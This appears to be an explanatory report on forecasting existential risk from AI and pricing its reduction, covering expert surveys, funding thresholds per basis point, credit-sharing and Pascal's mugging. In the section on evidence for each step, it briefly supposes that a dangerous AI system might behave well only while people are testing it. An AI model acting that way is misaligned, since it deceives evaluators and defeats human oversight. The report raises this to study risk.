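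Portfolio notes that the 2024 sample of published authors probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less. Interviews with twelve current and former employees of these companies appeared in 2026, and SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports some of their estimates. Geoffrey Irving put the chance of human extinction at about a half, and Neel Nanda put it at no less than 10%. The interviewers found these people through their own contacts and acknowledge that members of safety teams are overrepresented. Estimates can vary widely depending on who is asked. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience's median answer to an adapted version of the AI Impacts question was about 50%, ten times the researchers' median in 2023.

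### The newest panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the round of May and June 2026, in which the institute asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Panel members gave separate forecasts for a world in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

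| AI catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI. Assuming slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. These are not estimates of existential risk, since humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its people.

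The panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median expert 62%. Superforecasters in 2026 were therefore not generally less worried than experts about harm from AI. In the tournament, the two groups differed over much more extreme outcomes. The crucial question for those is whether a serious accident would grow into a global catastrophe or prompt governments to act first. The panel's written comments show the same disagreement.

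### Forecasts of what remedies would do

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* comes closer than most surveys to estimating how much remedies would lower a risk. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI over the following five years. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and revise their own.

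The experts gave probabilities for two scenarios. Under business as usual, governments and organisations continue as they are and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table gives the average probability of a catastrophe for five of the risks in each scenario. The relative reductions are calculated from the rounded figures.

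| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigations | Relative cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

Across the 24 risks, the largest absolute reductions came where the initial risk was high. Saeri and colleagues offer three possible explanations: the experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, work on them may already be under way, or a higher initial risk may simply leave more room for reduction. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations. However, room for reduction cannot fully explain the differences among the five risks in the table. Competition between developers has the lowest initial risk and the largest reduction, both relative and absolute,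 although the uncertainty about each average is several percentage points.

These results cannot be converted into leverage against existential risk. A catastrophe in this study could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a comparable harm to society, and COVID-19 cost the United States alone about 160 times that amount. The study also gives no cost for the mitigations. Saeri and colleagues deliberately described the mitigations only briefly, so different experts may have imagined different policies. Experts may also have lowered their second answer partly because the scenario described the mitigations as cost-effective.

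Surveys usually measure support for safety research rather than how much it would reduce risk. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 72% of respondents wanted more safety research. They may want more because they think it would greatly reduce the risk, or because it is cheap and the stakes are high. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security experts it surveyed think the risk of an AI catastrophe equals or exceeds what they would tolerate to keep pursuing leadership in AI. That is a reason to look for remedies, but it does not help in choosing between them.

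An earlier survey, *existential risk from ai survey results*, came closer to the question by asking 44 people how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical research on AI safety. The answer is an upper limit on how much all additional research could reduce the risk, but it does not show how much another $10 million would reduce it. One reader noted that the results were about the fourth highest of some fifteen published estimates, which he found surprising for a group of that size.

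### Why a conditional forecast may not measure an effect

A forecaster can also estimate the risk if a government adopts a policy and the risk if it does not. The difference between these estimates may not be the policy's effect, because governments are more likely to adopt drastic policies when the danger is greater.

The difference can be misleading. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe, and that a policy halves the risk in either case.

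| | Dangerous world | Safer world |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without the policy | 20% | 2% |
| Risk with the policy | 10% | 1% |
| Chance that governments adopt it | 80% | 20% |

If governments have adopted the policy, there is an 80% chance that the world is dangerous, so a forecaster should put the risk at 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1%, or 8.2%. If they have not adopted it, the chance of a dangerous world is 20%, so the forecast should be 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2%, or 5.6%. Both forecasts are correct, but comparing them makes the policy appear to raise the risk by 2.6 percentage points. Imposing the policy regardless of the danger would actually lower the average risk from 11% to 5.5%.

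Forecasts can also overstate a policy's effect. If only competent governments adopt the policy, their other good decisions may account for part of the lower risk. To estimate the policy's own effect, forecasters have to compare the same world with and without it, for example by imagining a close vote going each way. Saeri and colleagues' scenarios come fairly close to this, because their experts judged the same risks with and without extra efforts.

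The Forecasting Research Institute's figures for slow and rapid progress differ by eight percentage points by 2100, but a government would not necessarily gain that much by slowing AI down. Progress might be slow because of a technical barrier, a war that destroys chip factories, or an international agreement to limit AI, and the remaining danger would differ in each case. Panel members did give a causal reason for the gap, that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt, so part of the gap is probably a real effect of speed.

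Some forecasts concern only whether a policy will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert sees a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. This forecast helps estimate how much a campaign could raise the chance of such a restriction, but not how much the restriction would reduce the risk.

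An ordinary forecast may also allow for expected policies, as Ord's estimates do. A reader of Hanania's essay pointed out that some people may give low estimates because they expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. Suppose the risk is 20% without regulation and 1% with it, and regulation is 90% likely. The overall forecast is then 2.9%. Making regulation certain would lower the forecast by only 1.9 percentage points, even though the risk is 19 points lower with regulation than without it. A low forecast that already assumes regulation is likely can't show that regulation is unnecessary.

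### How reliable the numbers are

Small changes in a question can produce large changes in the answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists selection and framing among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. In 2023, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For whether every occupation could be automated, the equivalent date was 2116. In the 2024 survey, the two dates were still 56 years apart. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something as bad. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern.

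Wording matters especially for small probabilities. A forecaster who rounds 0.01% up to 0.1% changes an estimate by less than a tenth of a percentage point but makes the ceiling on what an intervention can achieve ten times as high. Few people have experience that would help them tell these probabilities apart.

Forecasts of existential risk for later dates such as 2100 can't be scored yet, but the tournament's short-term questions can be used to test the forecasters indirectly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes are known. AI advanced faster than either experts or superforecasters expected. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters a 2.3% chance. Across this question and three others on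 tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

This is a reason to raise the 2022 forecasts of AI risk, especially the superforecasters', to the extent that they depended on slow progress. But it doesn't show that the experts were right about extinction, since a system can solve mathematics problems sooner than expected without being more likely to kill everyone. Unlike with AI, both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

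Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than simple rules, such as assuming that nothing would change. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk. A funder therefore cannot settle the eightfold disagreement by trusting whoever has forecast more accurately so far.

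Waiting will not settle the disagreement soon either. Humanity surviving AI until 2100 would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03, so survival is as weak a test of the AI forecasts as it is of those for nuclear war. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, but they mostly concern technology, the economy and smaller disasters.

Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed methods for quantifying existential hazards, including surveys, models and historical records. They concluded that no method was best for every purpose, and that people in the field often repeated figures from poor applications of a method when better ones were available. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risk, replied that easier methods generally give worse results, so better estimates take more time and money. Beard and his colleagues accepted this trade-off but thought the field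 could easily improve both its rigour and its accessibility. They also noted that terms such as "existential catastrophe" can contain value judgements. Two experts who expect the same future may give different probabilities because only one regards human disempowerment as a catastrophe.

Baum also argued that a decision does not always require an exact probability, as the tournament's figures illustrate. Suppose a programme would cut the risk of extinction from AI up to 2100 by 1% of its original size, and the United States values each basis point of reduction at $340 billion, as it would at $10 million per statistical life. Ignoring the delay before the benefits arrive, the programme is worth about $130 billion on the superforecasters' median and about $1 trillion on the experts'. If it costs $50 billion, the government should pay for it on either estimate, so further argument about the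 size of the risk would not change the decision. If it costs $500 billion, the decision depends on which group is right. Either way, the government also needs evidence for the 1% cut, which neither group was asked to forecast.

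## Estimating the effect of an organisation or a policy

A donor or government deciding whether to fund a project needs to estimate how much risk it would remove. Surveys of experts rarely cover this, so evaluators have to make their own estimates. They can divide the achievements of a whole field among its projects, follow the steps by which a project might prevent a catastrophe, or reason from the most that humanity could do to reduce the risk.

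### Why nobody can test the final outcome

Medical researchers test a treatment by giving it to randomly chosen patients and comparing them with patients who did not receive it. NunoSempere (2026) explains in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* that this is impossible for existential risk, because nobody can create several worlds and try a different strategy in each. Even if researchers could, they would need about 140 million worlds with a project and another 140 million without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in risk from 10% to 9.99% at the usual standard of statistical significance.

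Researchers can sometimes test an intermediate outcome instead. A fellowship for new researchers could compare the applicants it barely accepted with those it barely rejected, since the two groups should be similar. Suppose it spends $1 million on the fifty people just above its bar. Three years later, thirty of them work on AI safety, compared with twenty of the fifty just below it. The fellowship seems to have added ten researchers at $100,000 each. With groups this small, though, the true number could be anywhere from almost zero to about twenty, so NunoSempere suggests combining several years of fellows.

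Many funders score projects on a checklist or trust the judgement of experienced grant-makers. NunoSempere accepts expert judgement in moderation but advises against checklists, because a project that scores twice as high is not necessarily twice as good. If each extra point stands for a tenfold larger effect, a project that scores 4 is a hundred times as good as one that scores 2. Evaluators can also count outputs such as research papers or meetings with policymakers, adjusted for quality. That works for similar organisations, but comparing a paper with a meeting requires estimating how much each reduces the risk.

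### Dividing up the achievements of a field

NunoSempere converts researchers into basis points of existential risk reduction by starting with the whole AI safety community. He estimates how much existential risk it has removed so far, divides its total cost by that figure, and values new researchers in proportion. He prefers this to modelling one researcher directly because the effect of a whole community is large enough for people to have some intuition about it, while one person's chance of averting a catastrophe is too small to picture.

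The outer columns of the table combine the most extreme values in his ranges, and the middle column uses illustrative values from inside them.

| | Cheapest combination | Middle case | Most expensive combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the field | 300 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Cost per person per year | $70,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Average years worked so far | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Total cost | $63 million | $1.5 billion | $10.5 billion |
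| Risk removed, in basis points | 200 | 50 | 1 |
| Cost per basis point | $315,000 | $30 million | $10.5 billion |

His own model gives a range of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, with a median of $26.7 million. The range is narrower than the one in the table because the inputs are rarely all extreme at once. Ten thousand researchers would also probably have removed more risk than three hundred, so both outer columns are unlikely.

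The most important input is the risk removed, which nobody has measured and whose assumed values span a 200-fold range. NunoSempere chose the lower end, 0.01 percentage points, because he thinks the community has had more than a negligible effect. He was confident that the effect was below five points and set two as a reasonable upper limit. SoGive noted that the risk removed could be higher than he assumed, the community smaller and the average career much shorter, all of which would lower the price. It also thought each person might cost more, which would raise it.

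The average price in his model is $93.8 billion per basis point, about 3,500 times the median. This average is misleading. Suppose a $100 million programme is equally likely to remove one basis point or a hundred. The price per basis point is then either $100 million or $1 million, which averages $50.5 million. But the programme removes 50.5 basis points on average, at about $2 million each. A funder with a fixed budget should therefore average the reductions first, then divide the budget by that average. In NunoSempere's model, a million dollars removes 0.136 basis points on average, or $7.4 million per basis point. That figure relies heavily on the optimistic cases, so anyone who doubts that the community has removed as much as two percentage points should expect a higher price.

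All these prices are averages over the money spent so far, and the next dollar may achieve less. If returns are logarithmic and began after the field had spent its first $1.5 million, the next dollar in the middle case achieves about a seventh as much as the average dollar, which raises the price from $30 million to about $200 million. The method also assumes that the community has reduced the risk, although NunoSempere acknowledges that the community may have drawn attention to AI and sped up its development.

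Combining this method with the fellowship example gives the fellowship's cost per basis point of risk removed. In the middle case, 15,000 years of work remove 50 basis points, so ten extra researchers who each work for five years would remove a sixth of a basis point. The fellowship costs $1 million and their salaries cost another $5 million. The total of $6 million works out to $36 million per basis point. Counting only the fellowship's own spending would give $6 million per basis point.

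### Following a campaign step by step

An evaluator can estimate a policy campaign's chance of success at each step and multiply the estimates. The invented figures below describe a $10 million campaign for a law on the testing of AI systems.

| Step | Assumed value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance that legislators pass the law | 5% | 5% |
| Share of companies that comply | 50% | 2.5% |
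| Relative cut in the risk if every company complies | 2% | 0.05% |
| Size of the risk | 10% | 0.005%, or 0.5 basis points |

The campaign removes half a basis point of risk in expectation, at a cost of $20 million per basis point. If it addressed a risk of 0.1%, it would remove only 0.005 basis points, at $2 billion per basis point.

Small errors at each step compound into a large one. If the first three values could each be half or double the figure in the table, the cost per basis point could be anywhere from $2.5 million to $160 million. The size of the risk is also uncertain. The campaign costs about $67 million per basis point if the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 matches the median estimate of the experts in the forecasting tournament, and about $530 million if it matches the superforecasters' median.

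Each value also has to be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Legislators often weaken a bill to pass it. If the version that passes would cut the risk by 0.5% instead of 2%, the price rises to $80 million. Multiplying the chance that some law passes by the effect of the original bill would hide that difference.

The table covers only one route to success. A campaign that loses the vote might still persuade companies to test their systems voluntarily, or make a later bill easier to pass. An evaluator who leaves out such routes will underestimate the campaign's effect. Including them requires more guesses, and an enthusiastic evaluator can overestimate the effect by adding too many routes.

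### The evidence for each step

Records of past bills show how often similar laws pass, and forecasters can estimate the chance for a particular bill, but neither measures how much a campaign adds to that chance. Suppose a typical campaign raises a bill's chance of passing from 10% to 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this effect, researchers would need nearly 700 bills with a campaign and nearly 700 without, even if they could choose at random which bills received one. There have been few campaigns on existential risk, so evaluators usually rely on interviews with legislators and their staff, or on forecasts made before and after the campaign.

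Compliance is easier to observe, because inspectors can check whether a company ran the tests and acted on the results. But if half the companies comply, the law does not necessarily bring half the benefit of full compliance. If the danger comes mainly from the two or three companies with the most powerful systems, their compliance matters far more than the average across all companies. If any careless company could cause the catastrophe, a law that half of them ignore might achieve almost nothing.

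The relative cut in the risk has the weakest support. Experts in Saeri and colleagues' study expected broad mitigations to roughly halve the probability of several AI catastrophes, but those catastrophes were much smaller than an existential one, and the mitigations included far more than one law. An evaluator can check whether the required tests would have caught the problems behind past accidents and near misses. But a system capable of causing an existential catastrophe might fail differently, for example by behaving well only while people are testing it.

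### How long commitments last

The estimate should also include how long the policy lasts. Suppose the 10% risk is spread evenly over fifty years, and legislators repeal the law after five. The law then affects only a tenth of the risk, and the cost rises from $20 million to $200 million per basis point. The cost would rise much less if most of the risk fell within those five years.

Voluntary commitments can be short-lived. In September 2023 the AI company Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, according to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026). Under the new version of the policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The pledge had lasted 29 months, so an evaluator who had expected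 it to last ten years would have overestimated its duration about fourfold. The pledge may still have had lasting effects, since other AI companies published their own safety frameworks while it was in force.

Laws are harder to abandon, but governments can delay them. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. The act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI built into products such as medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. An evaluation that ended when the act passed would have counted the benefits of these rules from the original dates.

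The two cases show that an evaluator should ask what would happen to a commitment once keeping it required a large sacrifice, though they cannot establish how long commitments typically last. A pledge to pause matters most when a company is close to building something dangerous and valuable, which is also when the company has the most to lose by keeping the pledge.

### Reasoning from what all humanity could do

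Another way to estimate a small project's effect is to imagine a far larger effort and credit the project with its share of the result. The philosopher Christian Tarsney uses this method in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, which examines the objection that the far future is too hard to predict to guide present choices. He derives a cautious estimate of what a modest sum can achieve from how much humanity could reduce existential risk if it devoted all its work to the task.

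Suppose, for illustration, that four billion people work 2,000 hours a year for a thousand years, a total of 8 × 10^15 hours, and that all this work lowers existential risk by only one percentage point. At $50 an hour, $10 million pays for 200,000 hours, or one part in 40 billion of the total. Those hours' proportional share of the reduction is 2.5 billionths of a basis point, so the price is $4 quadrillion per basis point.

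Almost any sensible project should exceed this minimum, because work on a problem usually has diminishing returns. The minimum doesn't hold, however, if work achieves nothing until it reaches a critical mass, or if the project is useless or harmful. It is also far too low to help a donor choose between two organisations. It is useful in arguments about whether such a tiny reduction in risk could still be worth more than helping people today.

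That comparison depends on how long the effect lasts. In Tarsney's more optimistic model, humanity eventually settles other star systems. Harris reports that, in this model, money spent on reducing existential risk does more good than a benchmark donation to help people now if the annual chance of some outside event cancelling the spending's effect is below about 0.000135. At that rate, an effect lasts about 7,400 years on average. Tarsney considers this rate towards the higher end of what is plausible, so the model favours the long-term project, but not conclusively.

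Grilo (2024), in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, expects effects to fade much sooner. He knows of no intervention whose estimated effects last more than a few centuries, and he infers that preventing near-term extinction may mainly lead to slightly longer futures instead of enormously valuable ones. If effects last 300 years on average, the annual chance that they are cancelled is about 25 times Tarsney's threshold. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that averting a death can add greatly to a person's life expectancy even if the danger would have lasted only a moment. The reply is strong if survivors will be fairly safe afterwards, so the dispute again depends on the risk in later centuries.

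### What a basis point is worth and what it costs

Writers have published many prices for reducing existential risk by a basis point, and some of them measure different things. NunoSempere thinks that confusing what a reduction is worth with what it costs has led people to overvalue projects. He once estimated that good headphones were worth between $6,000 and $100,000 to him in productivity and mental health, but he would be foolish to pay even $6,000, because excellent headphones cost less than $500.

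The value of reducing the risk by one basis point depends on whose lives count and how much a life is worth. Counting only Americans, at $10 million per life, gives about $340 billion. Khorton, a forum contributor, reached $3.5 billion by counting everyone alive and valuing each life at about $5,000, the cost of saving one through the best charities. Counting future generations can raise the figure almost without limit. Shulman and Thornley object that counting them in this way would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today to reduce the risk, so democratic governments cannot base policy on it.

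A funder with a limited budget also needs to know what else the money could buy. Suppose it has $1 billion and three opportunities, each of which it can fund in part:

| Project | Cost | Risk removed, in basis points | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $200 million | 20 | $10 million |
| B | $500 million | 10 | $50 million |
| C | $1 billion | 2.5 | $400 million |

All three cost less than Khorton's $3.5 billion per basis point. But a funder that spent its whole budget on C would remove only 2.5 basis points, while one that funded A and B first and put the remaining $300 million into C would remove 30.75. The funder's bar, the highest price it should pay per basis point, is then $400 million. With a budget of only $200 million, the bar would be $10 million.

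### Published bars for funding

NunoSempere proposes a low bar and a high one. For the low one, he assumes that funders concerned with existential risk have $3 billion to $15 billion between them and that the total risk is 7% to 30%. He reasons that they would gladly spend all their money to eliminate all the risk, so they should be willing to pay at least the average price of doing so, about $5.4 million per basis point. For example, removing an 18% risk for $9 billion would cost $5 million per basis point.

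This bar rises as the risk gets smaller. If the total risk were 1%, the same $9 billion would be spread over 100 basis points, and the bar would be $90 million per basis point. There would be less risk for the money to reduce, but good projects would not be cheaper.

For the high bar, NunoSempere imagines a "mega Manhattan project", named after the American programme that built the atomic bomb. In it, 10 million to 100 million people work for 5 to 50 years, at $20,000 to $200,000 a year each, and lower a risk from 100% to zero. The median cost is about $3 billion per basis point, with a range of $400 million to $23 billion. If a project costs more than this per basis point, even spending on the scale of the mega Manhattan project could not eliminate the risk at that price. He treats this as a sign of gross inefficiency and would reject the project.

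That rule can mislead when the risk is small. Asteroid surveys are roughly estimated to cost at least $10 billion per basis point, over three times the high bar. But the surveys were nearly complete after about $100 million of spending, so nobody needed to fund a larger project at that rate.

Other writers have suggested bars between these two, or above them. Linch Zhang's figure of $100 million to $1 billion was a gut judgement about the grants available. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave $200 trillion per world saved, which is $20 billion per basis point. She based this on a deliberately conservative estimate for research on faster responses to new pathogens, and meant it as a standard that would beat spending on global health. Grilo collected a number of such bars, and his median works out at about $460 million.

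| Figure | Dollars per basis point | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Value to living Americans, at $10 million per life | $340 billion | Worth |
| Khorton | $3.5 billion | Worth, judged against saving lives through charities |
| NunoSempere, AI safety research | $26.7 million (median) | Estimated cost |
| NunoSempere, low bar | $5.4 million | A price funders should gladly pay |
| Zhang | $100 million to $1 billion | Funding bar |
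| Grilo, median of collected bars | $460 million | Funding bar |
| NunoSempere, high bar | $3 billion | A price above which to reject a project |
| Cotra | $20 billion | Conservative cost, used as a bar |

If reducing extinction risk by one basis point saves 800,000 lives in expectation among the eight billion people alive today, Cotra's price is $25,000 per life. The best global health charities save a life for about a fifth of that, so spending at her price beats them only if future people count too. Zhang's range is $125 to $1,250 per life, which would beat those charities even if only present people counted.

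Agreement between these figures is weak evidence, because people base their estimates on one another's. In an unpublished document, for example, Thomas Kwa derived prices by working backwards from Zhang's estimate. Zhang warned against basing large decisions on his numbers. As far as Grilo knows, people always guess directly how much an intervention reduces the near-term risk of extinction.

The largest budget that a risk can justify on these grounds is the size of the risk multiplied by the maximum acceptable cost per basis point. At Zhang's lower bar of $100 million per basis point, eliminating Ord's asteroid and comet risk of 0.01 basis points would justify at most $1 million. Eliminating the existential risk from nuclear war would justify up to $1 billion, and eliminating the risk from AI up to $100 billion. A project that removes only part of a risk justifies a proportional share of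 that budget.

### Checking one published price

NunoSempere also cites the default settings of a Rethink Priorities model that compares spending on existential risk with spending on global health and animal welfare. According to him, the defaults describe a programme that costs $8 billion to $20 billion and reduces existential risk by 0.6%, which he gives as $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. These figures are inconsistent. If 0.6% means 0.6 percentage points, the programme removes 60 basis points of risk, at $133 million to $333 million each. To match his cost per basis point, it would have to remove 50 percentage points.

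Even the corrected cost per basis point may be too low. Rethink Priorities says its model measures a project's effect as a proportional reduction in the yearly risk. If the 0.6% is also a proportion, the programme would remove 0.6% of a 10% risk, which is six basis points, at $1.3 billion to $3.3 billion each. Mistaking a proportional reduction for an absolute one would understate the cost by a factor of ten here, and by a factor of a hundred if the risk were 1%.

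The larger problem is that the default values are only illustrative. Rethink Priorities built the model to show how assumptions affect results, and calls it inadequate for definitive comparisons. Its team later told users to put very little trust in the defaults, after failing to get experts to agree on better ones. The model runs up to 150,000 simulations, each with a randomly drawn outcome in which the project succeeds, fails or makes things worse. The spread of results shows how uncertain the outcome is under a given set of assumptions. But the model draws each input independently, and the team warns that correlations between inputs could reverse the results.

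### What evaluations of organisations have found

Evaluations of individual organisations contain few numerical estimates of how much risk the organisation removes. NunoSempere considers several organisations as possible benchmarks, and his findings are mostly judgements about how they work.

- MATS pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. He thinks it probably reduces risk at least as cheaply as the AI safety community does on average, because it selects its researchers carefully and has attracted some exceptional ones.
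- The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants, many of them for AI safety research. He finds it a poor benchmark because its results could vary greatly from year to year and it gets less for each extra dollar as it grows. It spends about an hour on each grant, and his unpublished research left him unimpressed by its record.
- ALLFED studies how to feed people after a global disaster. Its effect is hard to model because it depends on whether governments listen during a crisis and whether someone else puts its ideas into practice.
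- GovAI studies the governance of AI. He thinks it might be easier to model because it has set out clearly how its work is supposed to reduce risk.

His verdict on MATS depends on the estimate for the whole field. If the AI safety community has reduced the risk by one basis point rather than fifty, the cost of reducing it by funding an average researcher rises from $30 million to $1.5 billion per basis point, and the cost for MATS rises with it. The comparison between MATS and the rest of the field could still be right. That comparison may be all a donor needs if they have already decided to fund AI safety research, but a donor choosing between AI safety and pandemics needs to know the cost per basis point.

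Evaluators can also look for decisive problems before trying to estimate an organisation's value. NunoSempere suggests asking whether the organisation is doing anything, whether its costs are absurd, and whether another available project is better in every respect. Evaluators can use these questions to rule out a bad organisation on ordinary evidence, such as accounts and published work, but the questions are less useful for choosing between two competent ones.

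### Sharing the credit

Most successes need several organisations, and each can claim that the success would not have happened without it. Suppose a research group designs a policy, a campaign persuades legislators to adopt it, and a training programme supplies the inspectors. Together they remove three basis points of risk, but if any one of them were missing, the other two would remove none. Each has a counterfactual effect of three basis points, so their claims add up to nine.

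The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, divides the credit so that the shares add up to the total. Each organisation's share is the amount it adds when it joins, averaged over every possible order of joining. In this example, whichever organisation joins last adds all three basis points. Each is last in a third of the orders, so each receives one basis point.

The method also works when organisations duplicate each other. For two organisations, A and B, it gives A a share of

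½ × [*v*(A) − *v*(nobody)] + ½ × [*v*(A and B) − *v*(B)]

where *v* is the risk removed by the organisations in brackets. If either could remove three basis points alone and both together remove no more, A's share is half of three plus half of zero, or 1.5 basis points. B gets the same. Each organisation's counterfactual effect is zero, since the other would have done the job, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the work was worthless and close both.

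Calculating exact Shapley values requires knowing what every combination of organisations would have achieved, which for existential risk is even less feasible than running a trial. As a rough substitute, NunoSempere suggests lowering an estimate in proportion to the number of people or steps that a success requires.

The right measure depends on the decision. If the research group and the campaign have already done their work, a donor to the training programme adds three basis points by completing the set. Suppose instead that three donors are deciding at the same time, each organisation needs $60 million, and each donor will pay at most $30 million per basis point. Each donor credits its own grant with all three basis points, calculates a cost of $20 million per basis point, and agrees to pay. Together they spend $180 million on three basis points. That is $60 million per basis point, twice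 their limit, so they should have judged the plan as a whole.

### What others would have done instead

If an organisation had not existed, someone else might have done its work. If there is a 60% chance that another group would have secured the same law at about the same time, the first group should get credit for only 40% of the effect, and a cost of $20 million per basis point becomes $50 million. The step-by-step calculation above already allows for this because it uses only the chance that the campaign adds, so applying the discount again would count replaceability twice.

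Likewise, a company that delays a dangerous system reduces the risk by less if a competitor soon releases a similar one. Anthropic's revised policy reflects this concern by making the company's willingness to pause depend on its lead over competitors. An evaluator should ask how much time a pause would gain before someone else caught up, and whether it would make competitors more or less likely to pause too.

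Money is often replaceable as well. Suppose a donor gives $10 million to an organisation that removes a basis point of risk for every $20 million it spends, and another funder would otherwise have given it $8 million. The gift adds only $2 million to the organisation's budget, which removes 0.1 basis points. The other funder can spend its $8 million elsewhere. If its next-best project costs $100 million per basis point, the $8 million removes another 0.08. The gift therefore removes 0.18 basis points in total, at about $56 million per basis point rather than the $20 million calculated from the organisation's accounts.

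Funders who know this may each wait for the other to pay. If two funders agree on the best project but disagree about the second best, each would prefer the other to fund the best one, so that its own money can go to its second choice. NunoSempere also warns that when funders defer to one another, each may turn a project down because it assumes the others know something against it.

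## When the chance of making a difference is very small

A donor who gives $1 million to work that costs $100 million per basis point of risk removed reduces the risk by 0.01 basis points, so the gift has about a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe. The catastrophe itself may be far more likely: Ord's estimate for AI is 10%, which is 100,000 times as high. People often confuse these two probabilities, but the size of the risk is only an upper limit on the chance that a contribution prevents the catastrophe.

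### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a robber who has forgotten his gun and tries to talk the philosopher Blaise Pascal out of his wallet. The mugger claims to have magical powers and promises Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days of life in return for ten livres, which are worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The expected gain is therefore 100 happy days in exchange for one, so Pascal, who always maximises expected value, hands over the wallet. If Pascal had thought the chance was even smaller, the mugger could have made up for it by promising more days.

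Yudkowsky named the problem in 2007. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) discusses three main responses: accepting that tiny chances of huge payoffs may dominate a decision, limiting how good any outcome can be, or ignoring probabilities below some threshold. Kosonen concludes that every solution gives up some principle of rationality that seems compelling.

Critics often call work on AI safety a Pascal's mugging, and defenders often reply that it can't be one because the probability of an AI catastrophe ("p(doom)" in slang) is high. Thornley (2026) disagrees with both in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*. He imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven on heads or to hell on tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but that is no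 reason to pay, because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin. Whether you should pay depends on the probability that paying makes a difference.

The point is correct, but a reader of the essay replied that people who cite the high risk are usually discussing what society should do. Thornley agreed that they can then assume a government could reduce the risk substantially. An individual deciding whether to donate or change career can't assume the same about their own efforts.

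### Where to draw the line

The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring probabilities below 1 in 10,000 (one basis point), roughly the chance that a 56-year-old would die on a given day. Condorcet, a mathematician of the same period, suggested 1 in 144,768. If reducing existential risk by one basis point costs $100 million, Buffon's threshold would rule out every donation to existential risk reduction below $100 million, and Condorcet's every donation below about $7 million.

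Lewis (2023), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, argues that concerns about Pascal's mugging don't apply to probabilities of one in a million or more, because people routinely and sensibly act on them. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash caused by engine failure. Pilots still practise for engine failure in simulators and hold a briefing on it before every take-off. A pilot who skipped one briefing would almost certainly land safely, but few people would call the briefing a waste of time. Engineers also inspect buildings, although only about one building in a million collapses each year.

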